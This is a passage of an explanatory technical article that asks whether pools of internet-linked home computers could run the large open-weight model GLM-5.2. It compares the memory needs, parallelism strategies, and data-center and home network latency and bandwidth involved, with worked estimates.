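# Can internet-linked home computers replace data-center interconnect for running one large AI model?

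## What does it take to run one model on several machines?

A large language model is a program that continues text using a very long list of learned numbers, called weights. The machine running the model must keep these weights in memory, and the biggest models no longer fit on a single chip. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, estimate that a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 GB when each weight takes 16 bits. That is more than an 80 GB data-center chip such as NVIDIA's H100 can hold, and some open models are now ten times that size. Companies that serve such models split each copy across several chips in one building and connect the chips with very fast links.

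Home computers are another possible source of memory. A pool, or set of separately owned machines connected over the public internet, could hold a model too large for any one of its members. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) describes one attempt, the start-up's software for consumer graphics cards and internet delays of about 100 milliseconds. Running the model is harder than holding it, because the machines must exchange data for every piece of text they produce. The number and duration of those exchanges determine whether the pool is fast enough to be useful.

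GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, is a good test case because it is open-weight, so anyone may download and run it, and its dimensions are public. They appear in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the version whose architecture GLM-5.2 inherits, and in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, which draws on the published configuration file. GLM-5.3 (August 2026), which Z.ai built on the same base model, has the same dimensions.

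### One token's path through GLM-5.2

When a user types a question, software first splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that average about three quarters of an English word. A lookup table turns each token into a list of 6,144 numbers, called the token's activation. At 16 bits per number, the activation takes up about 12 KB, and it stays that size throughout the model.

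The activation then passes through 78 layers in order. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings". The layer then applies a feed-forward step, which multiplies the activation by large matrices of weights. The first three layers are dense, meaning they use the same matrices for every token. The other 75 use a mixture-of-experts design. Each has 256 smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer applies the eight highest-scoring experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses.

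Each token uses only about 40 billion of the model's 744 billion weights. The selection changes from token to token, so all 744 billion have to be available, which is a problem when memory is short.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token. It then feeds that token in at the first layer and repeats the process. This phase, called decoding, normally takes one pass through all 78 layers for each token of the answer, and no pass can begin before the previous one ends. The tokens of the user's question, however, are all known from the start, so the model can process them together, layer by layer, in a phase called prefill.

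For each new token, attention uses data from every earlier token. To avoid a lot of repeated computation, each layer stores a compact record of every token in what is called the KV cache. In GLM-5.2, a record is 576 numbers per layer, or about 90 KB per token over all layers at 16 bits, not counting a smaller index that helps the model search the cache. This is much less than in older designs. Prime Intellect calculates 0.82 MB per token for Llama-2 13B, a model with less than a fiftieth as many weights. Still, a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 0.9 GB in GLM-5.2, and each additional conversation needs its own cache.

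| Property of GLM-5.2 | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights in total | 744 billion |
| Weights active per token | about 40 billion |
| Layers | 78 (3 dense, 75 with experts) |
| Experts in each expert layer | 256, of which a token uses 8, plus 1 shared |
| Activation | 6,144 numbers, about 12 KB |
| KV cache per token | 576 numbers per layer, about 90 KB over all layers |
| Vocabulary | 154,880 tokens |
| Longest text | about 1 million tokens |

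### Too big for any consumer graphics card

At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 TB. Most people who run large models on modest hardware use quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision. Four bits per weight would give 372 GB, but the real files are larger. NVIDIA's catalogue page *GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the 4-bit version at 433 GB, and Lorbus's page for a community build, *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, gives about 459 GB. Lorbus attributes the extra size to keeping the attention weights, the shared experts and a few whole layers at 16 bits to protect quality, and to storing scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers.

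The loss of precision seems to have little effect on the model's quality. NVIDIA (2026) compared its 4-bit version with the 8-bit one on five benchmarks, and the two scored within a point of each other on every one.

An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 GB of memory, so holding 433 GB would take 19 of them, not counting space for the KV cache. Even with 96 GB workstation cards, Lorbus calls for at least six for the weights alone and recommends eight. No consumer card has nearly enough memory to hold the model, so anyone who wants to run it on such cards has to split it in some way.

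### Why reading weights sets the pace

To decode one token, a chip has to fetch about 40 billion weights from its memory. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, then doesn't need it again until the next token. At 4 bits per weight, that is four operations for every byte fetched. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) compares this with an ordinary processor, which can do about a trillion operations per second but moves only about 50 GB per second from main memory, so it needs 20 operations per byte to stay busy. Graphics chips need even more. Prime Intellect calculates that an H100 needs 295 operations per byte with 16-bit numbers.

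In other words, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting, and the speed of decoding one conversation depends on how fast memory can deliver weights:

time per token ≈ bytes of active weights / memory bandwidth

Generating one token with GLM-5.2 requires reading 40 billion weights, or 20 GB at 4 bits per weight. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Lan, 2026) lists memory bandwidths of 672 GB per second for an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER, a mid-to-high-range gaming card, and 546 GB per second for Apple's M4 Max laptop and desktop chip. At those speeds, reading the weights takes 30 milliseconds per token (34 tokens per second) on the gaming card and 37 milliseconds (27 tokens per second) on the Apple chip. At a desktop processor's 50 GB per second, it takes 0.4 seconds. None of these could hold the model on its own, but the total reading time is the same for a chain of them,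 because each machine reads only the layers it holds, one machine after another.

These are best cases. The 20 GB assumes that every active weight takes 4 bits, but Lorbus's recipe keeps many parts at 16 bits, so a pass reads closer to 50 GB. Reading the KV cache adds less than 0.2 GB in total, because GLM-5.2's attention selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens in each layer.

When several tokens go through in the same pass, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. The arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, so in a dense model the extra tokens add very little time. Saxena, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that sending up to seven extra tokens through the dense model Llama-3-8B made the pass at most 3% slower. This effect makes prefill efficient, along with services that decode many users' conversations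 together. Speculative decoding tries to get the same benefit for a single user by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

GLM-5.2 is not dense, however, and there the extra tokens cost more, since each may call on different experts. Saxena and colleagues also tested Mixtral, a model that uses two of eight experts per layer, and with seven extra tokens the pass took 2.3 to 3 times as long. How bad would it be for GLM-5.2? If routers chose at random, the expected number of distinct experts that *n* tokens need in one layer would be

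N × (1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ)

where N is the number of experts and m the number each token uses. With N = 256 and m = 8, one token needs 8 experts, four tokens need about 31 and eight need about 57. The attention weights and other common parts, some 17 of the 40 billion, need only one reading per pass whatever happens. Taking both together, a pass over four tokens reads 2.6 times as many weights as a pass over one, and a pass over eight reads 4.5 times as many.

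In real text, neighbouring tokens share more experts than they would by chance. In three models that Lan traced, a token shared 36% to 49% of its experts with the token before it, where random choice would give 6% to 13%. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, eight tokens together needed only 43% of the expert reads that they would have needed separately. The same overlap in GLM-5.2 would reduce the time for an eight-token pass to about 2.4 times that of a one-token pass, but GLM-5.2's actual overlap could be different.

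Software also limits the saving. Lan found that on short passes three common engines for home hardware (llama.cpp on NVIDIA cards, llama.cpp on Apple chips, and MLX-LM) lose most of it because they handle each token's experts separately. A modified version that fetched each expert only once moved data more slowly, so it became faster only when a pass had at least five to eight tokens, or never did. For GLM-5.2, a pass with eight tokens will probably take two to five times as long as a pass with one. That is still less time per token, but the extra tokens add substantially to each pass.

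### Three ways to split a model

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. With 20 machines, each would hold about four of GLM-5.2's layers. Each machine runs the activation through its layers and sends the result, 12 KB per token, to the next machine. The last machine picks the new token and sends it back to the first. Each pass therefore requires one network transfer per stage. For a single conversation, only one machine works at a time.

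Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside every layer across the machines, so that they all work on the same token at the same time. Each machine reads only its share of the weights, so this method can speed up a single conversation, which a pipeline cannot do. But the machines must communicate constantly, because each computes only a partial result. The layer cannot continue until they have added their results together and each has received the sum. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens in all 78 layers, usually more than once per layer.

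Expert parallelism places different experts on different machines. After the router chooses a token's eight experts, the token's activation travels to the machines that hold them, and the results travel back before the next layer can start. Each of the 75 expert layers therefore requires two trips, unless the chosen experts are on the machine that already holds the activation. This traffic is a burden even inside data centers. *GLM-5* reports that the model's developers used fewer layers than in the previous generation to limit it.

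Operators often combine these methods. In each, the number of exchanges between machines depends on the number of passes. A pass over eight tokens sends larger messages than a pass over one, but the machines don't have to wait more often.

### Delay and bandwidth

People tend to speak of a "fast" connection as if speed were one quantity. For a single message it is two:

transfer time = delay + bytes / bandwidth

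Delay is how long the first bit takes to arrive, and bandwidth is how many bytes per second follow it. On an illustrative link with a one-way delay of 20 milliseconds and an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, one token's 12 KB activation needs 20 milliseconds of delay plus 5 milliseconds of sending. A thousand times the bandwidth would only shorten the trip from 25 milliseconds to 20, because the delay would remain. The activations for a 10,000-token prompt come to 123 MB and take 49 seconds to send, so the 20-millisecond delay is negligible.

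Delay is therefore the main constraint on decoding one conversation, and bandwidth is the main constraint on prefill. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) makes the same point about data centers, where decoding sends small messages very often and delay matters more than bandwidth. Delays are microseconds on data-center networks and tens of milliseconds on home connections.

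### How fast is fast enough?

Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, or a little over five tokens per second. A chat model that writes at that pace is just about tolerable for a user who reads along. Commercial services aim much higher. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs*, in which a team at the company DaoCloud describes serving GLM-5.2 in 2026, sets a target of about 50 tokens per second per user and warns that the reading experience "degrades noticeably" below it. This is a supplier's judgment, unsupported by a user study, but it gives some idea of what customers expect.

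Reading speed is also too lenient a test for current models, which often write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. Users wait through most of that reasoning without reading it. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens is a reasonable basis for estimating the wait, though coding can need far more. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2 wrote about 96,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own coding benchmark at its highest effort setting.

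| Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens | Time for 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 minutes | 13 hours |
| 5 (reading speed) | 33 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| 30 | 5.6 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 50 | 3.3 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 500 | 20 seconds | 3.2 minutes |

A model that generates 2 tokens per second suits jobs left running overnight. At 30 tokens per second a patient person can work with it, and at 500 the wait hardly interrupts their thinking. Five tokens per second may be enough for short answers, but a sensible minimum for reasoning is closer to 30.

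All these speeds are single-stream speeds, the rate at which one user receives one answer. Operators also care about aggregate throughput, the total across all conversations served at once, which can be much higher. DaoCloud's 24 data-center chips handled about 700 simultaneous requests with prompts of 8,000 tokens. If all 700 were decoding at the target rate of 50 tokens per second, the system would produce 35,000 tokens per second. With prompts of 256,000 tokens, the same chips handled only about 25 requests at a time.

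Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, write the distinction as two formulas. If a pass through the whole model takes T seconds, including the time spent waiting for other machines, then

single-stream speed = 1 / T

aggregate throughput = S × B / T

where S is the number of pipeline stages and B the number of conversations that travel together in one batch. The formulas assume one token per conversation per pass, and enough conversations to keep every stage busy. Take a chain of 20 home machines that needs half a second per pass, with a different conversation at each stage. It would write 40 tokens per second in total, and every one of its 20 users would still wait 83 minutes for a reasoning trace.

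## How do data-center links compare with home internet connections?

Data centers connect AI chips at two levels. Within a group called a scale-up domain, the links are fast enough for the chips to work as one large chip. A slower network connects these groups to each other.

### Links inside a data center

NVIDIA's newest scale-up domain is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics chips (GPUs) connected by NVLink. NVIDIA describes it as in full production and lists the NVLink bandwidth as 3 TB per second for each GPU, or 216 TB per second for the rack. An older NVIDIA page lists 3.6 TB per second for each GPU but marks its figures as preliminary. Both per-GPU figures combine the two directions, so at 3 TB per second a GPU can send 1.5 TB per second while receiving the same amount. Internet providers measure speed in bits. There are eight bits in a byte, so 1.5 TB per second is 12,000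 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

GPUs have less bandwidth between racks than within one. Each Rubin GPU has 1,800 Gb/s in each direction for traffic to other racks, about a seventh of its NVLink bandwidth. The gap was larger in the previous generation, for which *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) lists 900 GB/s (7,200 Gb/s) in each direction over NVLink and one 400 Gb/s network card per GPU, an eighteenth as much.

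Delay is harder to specify because it depends on what one counts. A signal crosses two meters of cable in about 10 nanoseconds, so nearly all the delay inside a rack comes from chips and software. *SHIP* (Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 nanoseconds per hop between Groq's chips, which run in lockstep on a schedule that software computes in advance. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes about 1 microsecond per hop between neighboring NVIDIA GPUs using the fastest standard protocol, so a message and its reply would take about 2 microseconds.

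A complete exchange among several GPUs takes longer because it involves several hops and some preparation. *NCCLbpf* (2026) reports about 32 microseconds for small exchanges over NVLink on an eight-GPU server, using NVIDIA's standard communication library. Better software can shorten this time. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) compared new all-reduce routines with five existing implementations on a 72-GPU rack, and the new routines were the fastest for some message sizes.

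Messages between servers must also pass through network cards. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) measured round trips of 16 to 24 microseconds for small messages between two H100 chips, depending on the software.

### Links at home

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) counts a connection as broadband if it downloads at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s) or more and uploads at 20 Mb/s or more. Upload speed matters more for a pool of home computers, because whatever one home receives, another has to send, and most connections upload more slowly than they download.

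Home download speeds are often well above the federal broadband standard. *Updating the FCC Definition of Broadband*, a post on the telecom blog POTs and PANs, reports that 70% of US homes subscribe to 200 Mb/s or more, but many cable networks still upload at far below 100 Mb/s. Fiber plans usually offer the same speed both ways, often between 300 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s. Starlink's satellite service is slower, with US medians of 118 Mb/s down and 17 Mb/s up in 2025, according to data from the speed-testing company Ookla reported by the trade site Telecompetitor. By the end of that year, 44.7% of Starlink users had speeds that met the federal standard in both directions.

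The FCC's *Measuring Broadband America* (2011) reported average delays at busy times of 17 milliseconds on fiber, 28 on cable and 44 on DSL, which runs over telephone wires. These figures are old, and a good fiber connection today often reaches a nearby server in 5 milliseconds or less. Telecompetitor reported that Starlink's delay was below 40 milliseconds in only ten US states in late 2025, up from one a year earlier.

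The table combines these figures with typical values for home networks and for fiber and cable plans. Equipment varies a lot, especially Wi-Fi. Round-trip times for the internet connections are to a nearby test server, so they leave out the other home's connection and most of the distance between the two homes.

| Link | Receiving | Sending | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, 72 GPUs in one rack | 12,000 Gb/s | 12,000 Gb/s | about 2 microseconds |
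| Data-center network, between racks | 1,800 Gb/s | 1,800 Gb/s | roughly 20 microseconds |
| Direct cable between two DGX Station workstations | 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | roughly 20 microseconds |
| Direct cable between two DGX Spark desktops | 200 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | tens of microseconds |
| Home Ethernet | 1–2.5 Gb/s | 1–2.5 Gb/s | 0.2–0.5 milliseconds |
| Home Wi-Fi | 0.2–1 Gb/s | 0.2–1 Gb/s | 2–10 milliseconds |
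| Fiber internet | 300–1,000 Mb/s | 300–1,000 Mb/s | 3–17 milliseconds |
| Cable internet | 200–1,000 Mb/s | 10–100 Mb/s | 10–28 milliseconds |
| Starlink | 118 Mb/s | 17 Mb/s | 40 milliseconds or more in most states |

The 20-microsecond delay for data-center networks comes from the H100 measurement, but newer racks may differ somewhat. The delays for the two direct cables are estimates based on the same measurement, since these machines use similar network cards.

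### Where the delay between two homes comes from

When a computer in a New York home sends one token's activation to a computer in a Los Angeles home, the message passes through an access network, which is the provider's local network, at each end. On cable, many homes share a line, so the modem takes a few milliseconds to request a time slot before it sends. DSL often spreads data out over time to protect it from electrical noise, which also adds delay. With the FCC's old averages, two cable homes would be 56 milliseconds apart even if they were in the same town. For a mix of current fiber and cable connections, 10 to 40 milliseconds is a reasonable estimate for both ends together.

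Between the two access networks, the message passes through perhaps a dozen routers, each of which adds only microseconds of delay when idle. Detours add more delay, because cables follow roads, railways and coastlines, and traffic between two neighbors with different providers may go through another city. Home routers also block unsolicited incoming connections. Software can usually get around this, but some pairs of machines have to communicate through a relay server, which makes the path longer.

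Then there is distance. Light travels at 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and at about 200,000 km per second in glass fiber. New York and Los Angeles are about 3,940 km apart in a straight line, so the shortest possible round trip through glass is

2 × 3,940 km / 200,000 km per second ≈ 39 milliseconds

In practice, servers in the two cities usually exchange a message and a reply in 60 to 70 milliseconds. The next table gives the same comparison for other distances, and its last column adds 10 to 40 milliseconds for the two homes' access networks.

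| Path | Straight-line distance | Minimum round trip in glass | Typical, between servers | Estimate, between homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one city | 30 km | 0.3 ms | 1–3 ms | 10–40 ms |
| New York to Los Angeles | 3,940 km | 39 ms | 60–70 ms | 70–110 ms |
| London to New York | 5,570 km | 56 ms | 70–75 ms | 80–115 ms |
| London to Sydney | 17,000 km | 170 ms | 250–280 ms | 260–320 ms |

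Delay on the transatlantic route is already close to its minimum, because the cables run fairly straight and have few stops along the way. Within a city, almost all the delay comes from the access networks. Prime Intellect designed its software for a delay of 100 milliseconds, which would suit a pool of computers spread across the United States or the North Atlantic.

The distance to a satellite sets a minimum delay for satellite internet. Older services use satellites about 36,000 km up. A message and its reply cover that height four times, which takes 480 milliseconds at the speed of light. Starlink's satellites fly at about 550 km, where the same four trips take 7 milliseconds. Most of Starlink's remaining delay comes from scheduling, routing and the journey on the ground.

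These times assume that the line is free. When a home sends data faster than its connection can carry it, the excess waits in a queue in the modem or router. If a photo backup has 1 MB queued on a 20 Mb/s connection, a 12 KB activation that arrives behind it waits 0.4 seconds. The pool can also cause this problem itself. A 10,000-token prompt takes 49 seconds to upload and could stall another user's conversation for that long unless the software sends small messages first. Some routers already manage their queues this way and keep the added delay to a few milliseconds.

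The delay also varies from one message to the next, which is called jitter. Wi-Fi interference and brief queues are common causes, and a lost message adds at least one extra round trip because the sender has to notice the loss and resend it. An occasional late message hardly matters in a video call, but it matters much more when many machines have to wait for each other. If each of 20 machines is independently late 5% of the time, all 20 are on time in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of exchanges. Estimates based on the average round-trip time therefore make a pool look faster than it is.

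### How large is the gap, and can money close it?

For two homes in the same region, 20 Mb/s of upload and a round-trip time of 40 milliseconds are reasonable working figures. Compared with NVLink in a Vera Rubin rack, that gives:

- bandwidth: 12,000 Gb/s against 20 Mb/s, or 600,000 to 1
- delay: 40 milliseconds against 2 microseconds, or 20,000 to 1

The delay ratio is smaller when the comparison uses a slower data-center figure. One home round trip takes about 2,000 times as long as a round trip between servers, and over 1,000 times as long as the complete eight-GPU exchange in *NCCLbpf*.

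The bandwidth ratio looks worse, but it is easier to improve. Upgrading the home to 1 Gb/s of upload reduces it from 600,000 to 12,000, and a 10 Gb/s fiber plan, which some providers already sell, reduces it to 1,200. The glass fiber isn't the obstacle, since a single strand in a long-distance cable can carry many terabits per second. The expense is in the equipment at each end and in digging up streets. But NVLink bandwidth per GPU has also more than tripled in two generations, from 900 GB per second on Hopper chips to 3 TB per second on Rubin (both directions added together), so home connections have to improve faster than that to catch up. A pool of home computers can still be useful without matching NVLink, since sending one token's activation takes only 0.1 milliseconds with 1 Gb/s of upload.

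Investment can reduce delay, but distance sets a minimum. Faster access networks and well-managed queues might cut the New York to Los Angeles round trip from around 90 milliseconds towards 60, and a perfectly straight cable would bring it to 39. Hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass, could lower the limit to about 26 milliseconds. That would still be 13,000 times the NVLink figure, and no future cable could do better, because a signal cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum.

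A pool can also reduce delay by choosing machines that are close together. At 50 km, the minimum round trip through optical fiber is half a millisecond, 250 times that of NVLink. Current access networks are much slower than that, so delays within a city could fall a lot. But it is hard to find enough suitable machines in one city whose owners will leave them on at the same time. A pool that accepts volunteers from anywhere has more memory but much longer delays.

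### Machines in one room

When machines are on the same desk, distance adds almost no delay, so the link's performance depends on the equipment. Ordinary gigabit Ethernet has 50 times the upload speed of a 20 Mb/s internet connection, and its delay is around one-hundredth of the 40 milliseconds between homes. Much of that advantage is lost over Wi-Fi. NVIDIA advises against using Wi-Fi to link DGX Sparks, its small desktop AI computers, because "the data will not move between devices quickly enough", and recommends a direct 200 Gb/s cable instead.

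The DGX Station is a larger workstation with a data-center GPU. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (November 2026) describes how NVIDIA used two of them to run GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2. The 4-bit version takes up about 464 GB, but each Station's GPU has only 252 GB of its fastest memory, so NVIDIA uses tensor parallelism to split the model between the two GPUs. One of the machines returns the answer.

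Two 400 Gb/s cables connect the Stations directly, without a switch, according to NVIDIA's *Combined memory and compute over a direct high-speed link*. No NVLink runs between the machines. The cables form separate paths, and the GLM-5.3 guide uses one of them. The network cards can read and write the other machine's GPU memory without going through its main processor, which saves time on every message. Owners have to test this direct memory access on both paths before they start the model.

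One 400 Gb/s cable has a thirtieth of NVLink's bandwidth but 20,000 times the home's 20 Mb/s upload speed. Its delay is probably about ten times NVLink's and a two-thousandth of the delay between homes. The link between two Stations is therefore much closer to a data-center link than to the connections in a pool of home computers, even if both Stations are in the same home.

In NVIDIA's coding benchmark, total output peaked at 608 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests, an average of 38 per request. With 32 requests, the total fell to 385 tokens per second, and the average request took seven and a half minutes. At the peak, each conversation received a new token every 26 milliseconds on average, including the time for all communication between the two machines. Some passes through the model produced more than one token because the setup used a form of speculative decoding. A round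 trip between New York and Los Angeles through glass fiber takes at least 39 milliseconds, longer than the benchmark's average time per token.

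## Can home machines share the work within each layer?

With tensor parallelism, a pool of 20 equal machines could read the weights needed for each token in a twentieth of the time one machine would take. But the machines all have to exchange results in the middle and at the end of every layer.

### Why each layer needs two exchanges

In outline, the feed-forward step multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix. An example shows how two machines can share this work. Suppose the activation is (1, 2), the first matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the second has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 0). The function replaces negative numbers with zero. A single machine gets (3, 6) from the first multiplication, which the function leaves unchanged, and (12, 3) from the second.

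To split the work, machine 1 takes the first column of the first matrix and the first row of the second matrix. Machine 2 takes the other column and row.

| | After its column | After its row |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 3 | (6, 3) |
| Machine 2 | 6 | (6, 0) |
| Sum | | (12, 3) |

Neither machine has the right answer, but the sum of their answers is right. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder-Residual*, write the general rule for an activation X and matrices A and B, leaving out the function in between:

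(XA)B = (XA₁)B₁ + (XA₂)B₂

The machines don't need to communicate between the two multiplications, because the function works on each number separately. They do need to add up their results before the next step, because applying that step to each machine's part and then adding can give a different answer. For example, if one machine holds −5 and another holds 8, adding them and then replacing negative numbers with zero gives 3, but replacing negative numbers with zero on each machine before adding gives 8.

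Attention splits in a similar way. Its many "heads" process the earlier tokens independently of one another, so each machine can take some of the heads and the matching slice of the matrix that combines them. The machines again end up with partial results. *Towards Low-bit Communication for Tensor Parallel LLM Inference* (2024) identifies two points where a layer needs an all-reduce, one after attention and one after the feed-forward step. A layer with experts still needs only these two if every machine holds a slice of every expert.

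### What 156 exchanges cost

The time a token spends on the network is then

layers × all-reduces per layer × time per all-reduce

For GLM-5.2, that means 78 × 2 = 156 all-reduces for every token. If each takes 10 microseconds, they add 1.6 milliseconds. If each takes one 30-millisecond round trip between homes, they add 4.7 seconds, and a 10,000-token reasoning trace takes 13 hours.

| Link | Time per all-reduce | Network time per token | Tokens per second at most |
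|---|---|---|---|
| Fast data-center link | 10 microseconds | 1.6 ms | 640 |
| Home Ethernet | 0.2–0.5 ms | 31–78 ms | 13–32 |
| Home Wi-Fi | 2–10 ms | 0.3–1.6 s | 0.6–3 |
| Two homes in one region | 30 ms | 4.7 s | 0.2 |
| New York to Los Angeles | 70–110 ms | 11–17 s | under 0.1 |

These figures assume one token per pass, one round trip per all-reduce, no time for computing or sending, and no late messages. Most of these assumptions favor the home pool. One round trip is enough if every machine sends its partial result to a hub, which adds them up and returns the sum. But with 20 machines, the hub has to upload 19 copies of a 12 KB activation for each all-reduce. That takes 93 milliseconds at 20 Mb/s, so the hub needs a much faster connection. The machines could instead send their partial results directly to each other. Each all-reduce would then take only the one-way delay of 15 milliseconds,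 or 2.3 seconds per token, but every home would have to upload 19 copies.

Late messages add to the delay. If each of 20 machines is late 5% of the time, about 100 of the 156 exchanges have to wait for at least one late machine.

A single machine with the memory speed of a good gaming card would need 30 to 75 milliseconds to read the active weights of GLM-5.2, depending on how many of them take 16 bits. Twenty such machines working in parallel would need 1.5 to 4 milliseconds. Splitting the work therefore saves at most about 70 milliseconds of reading but adds 4.7 seconds of communication. For the split to save time overall, each all-reduce would have to take less than half a millisecond, which is just about possible between wired machines in one home.

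Erdil derives a formula for the number of chips that gives the shortest time per token:

N = (reading time on one chip / (layers × all-reduces per layer × delay per hop))^(2/3)

With a reading time of 30 milliseconds and a delay of 1 microsecond per hop, the best number of machines for GLM-5.2 is about 33. With 15 milliseconds per hop, the formula gives a number far below one, so adding a second machine always makes decoding slower. A pool would still need the other machines for their memory, despite the loss of speed.

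Zhang and colleagues report that all-reduces can take up 38% of the time when a model with 70 billion weights runs on eight chips, even with fast NVLink connections between them. *SiFAR* (2026) reports that, for small messages, most of an all-reduce is spent on synchronization rather than on moving or adding numbers, and proposes ways to shorten these waits inside a data center. Better software cannot do the same between two homes, because most of the wait there is the time data takes to travel.

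### An experiment on home hardware

*TPI-LLM* (Li, Guizani and colleagues, 2024) describes a tensor-parallel system for laptops and other weak devices. One machine, the master, keeps the user's text and divides the attention heads and feed-forward weights among the others, giving more to the more powerful machines. Each device holds only a few layers' weights in memory at a time and loads the next ones from disk while it computes and communicates. This let eight devices run Llama 2-70B with 3.1 GB of memory each.

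They also compared ways to do an all-reduce at home, using an emulated network of eight devices, each behind its own home router, with a central router connecting the home routers. A message between two devices crosses four links. In a star, the workers send their results to the master and get the sum back, so an all-reduce takes eight link delays. A tree takes 16, and a ring, in which each device passes data to its neighbor, takes 56. Rings are popular for large amounts of data because they spread the load evenly, but the messages here are small, so the number of steps matters more. For GLM-5.2 on 20 home machines, each all-reduce in a ring would take 38 steps of 15 milliseconds, which adds up to 89 seconds per token.

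Li and colleagues found that raising the bandwidth from 300 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s had little effect on the time per token. They conclude that delay, not bandwidth, is the bottleneck in an all-reduce. But this test is weak evidence that delay matters. The emulated links had a delay of only 1 millisecond, so Llama 2-70B's 160 all-reduces, at eight link delays each, would account for only 1.3 of the 26.1 seconds it took per token. Li and colleagues name computation as the main bottleneck in the whole system. Their better evidence on delay comes from a separate test in which each all-reduce carried only 4 bytes, too little for bandwidth to matter, and took much longer with higher link delay.

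Sharing did help in a later test with four real laptops on a home Wi-Fi network. Llama 2-7B took 5 seconds per token on the four laptops and 8 seconds on one laptop that used the same method of loading weights from disk. For the larger Yi-34B, the times were 29 and 55 seconds.

This result depended on the laptops being slow. With Llama 2-7B, the four laptops spent 11 milliseconds on a layer's attention, 17 on its feed-forward step and 14 on each all-reduce, so there was plenty of computing to share. A gaming card reads a whole layer of GLM-5.2 in a millisecond or less. Sharing the computation saves less time on faster machines, while the exchanges take as long as before. Running a large model at a usable speed requires fast machines, and they gain nothing from tensor parallelism over the internet.

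### Sending tokens to experts

Expert parallelism requires fewer exchanges. The most favorable arrangement for a home pool puts everything except the routed experts on one machine. In GLM-5.2 these common parts come to about 17 billion weights, or 8.5 GB at 4 bits each, so they fit on a gaming card. The other machines hold only experts. The central machine has to wait for one round trip in each of the 75 expert layers:

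75 × 30 milliseconds ≈ 2.3 seconds per token

The 75 round trips add 2.3 seconds per token, half the delay of tensor parallelism, but this still allows less than one token every two seconds. If the eight chosen experts are on eight different machines, the central machine must also upload 98 KB per layer. At 20 Mb/s, this takes 39 milliseconds per layer and brings the total to more than 5 seconds per token. Uploading at 1 Gb/s would nearly eliminate the sending time but not the 2.3 seconds of round-trip delay. On a data-center network with a round trip of 20 microseconds, the same 75 trips would add 1.5 milliseconds.

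The central machine can skip a trip only if it holds all eight experts that the token needs in that layer. If the router chose experts at random and the machine held half of them, it would skip 0.35% of the trips. To skip half of the trips, it would have to hold about 92% of the experts, and a machine with that much memory would have little need for the pool. Real routers favor some experts over others, which improves the odds, but developers usually train them to spread tokens fairly evenly.

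### Making do with the experts at hand

Block's *Mesh LLM*, open-source software for pooling computers, avoids the network trips in a different way. When a mixture-of-experts model is too big for one machine, the software gives every machine all the shared parts, a core set of the most important experts, and some additional experts that vary by machine. Each machine then handles its own conversations using only the experts it has. No data passes between machines while they generate text, so network delay affects only the start of an answer.

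The drawback is that no conversation uses the full model. When the router would have selected an expert on another machine, it has to use one on the local machine instead. Block's description of the software includes no measurements of how much this reduces quality, but the reduction must depend heavily on how many experts fit on each machine.

Very few of GLM-5.2's experts fit on an ordinary card. One expert from each of the 75 expert layers takes up about 1.4 GB at 4 bits per weight. A 24 GB card that also holds the common parts can hold about ten of the 256 experts in each layer, before counting the KV cache. Each token uses eight experts per layer, so a router limited to those ten would have almost no choice. A 96 GB workstation card could hold about 60 per layer, and holding half of the 256 would take 190 GB.

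Duplication also wastes the pool's memory. Twenty 24 GB cards together have 480 GB, more than the 433 GB that NVIDIA's 4-bit version takes up. But if each card holds ten experts per layer and five of those are the same on every card, the pool holds only 105 of each layer's 256 experts.

A reduced model may still do well on a narrow task, such as coding, if the software keeps the experts that matter for that task. This is a sensible way to use machines with a lot of memory, but each machine then runs its own smaller model instead of sharing the work of one large model.

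### Models that synchronize less

The 156 exchanges result from GLM-5.2's architecture. Designers could build a model that needs fewer, and several groups have tried because all-reduces slow down data centers too.

Some of this work reduces the data sent in each exchange. *Towards Low-bit Communication for Tensor Parallel LLM Inference* sends a few of the numbers at 16 bits and the rest at 4. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) adds up only part of the activation across machines and lets the rest differ. Smaller messages would help a home hub with slow upload, but they don't reduce the network delay in each exchange or the number of exchanges.

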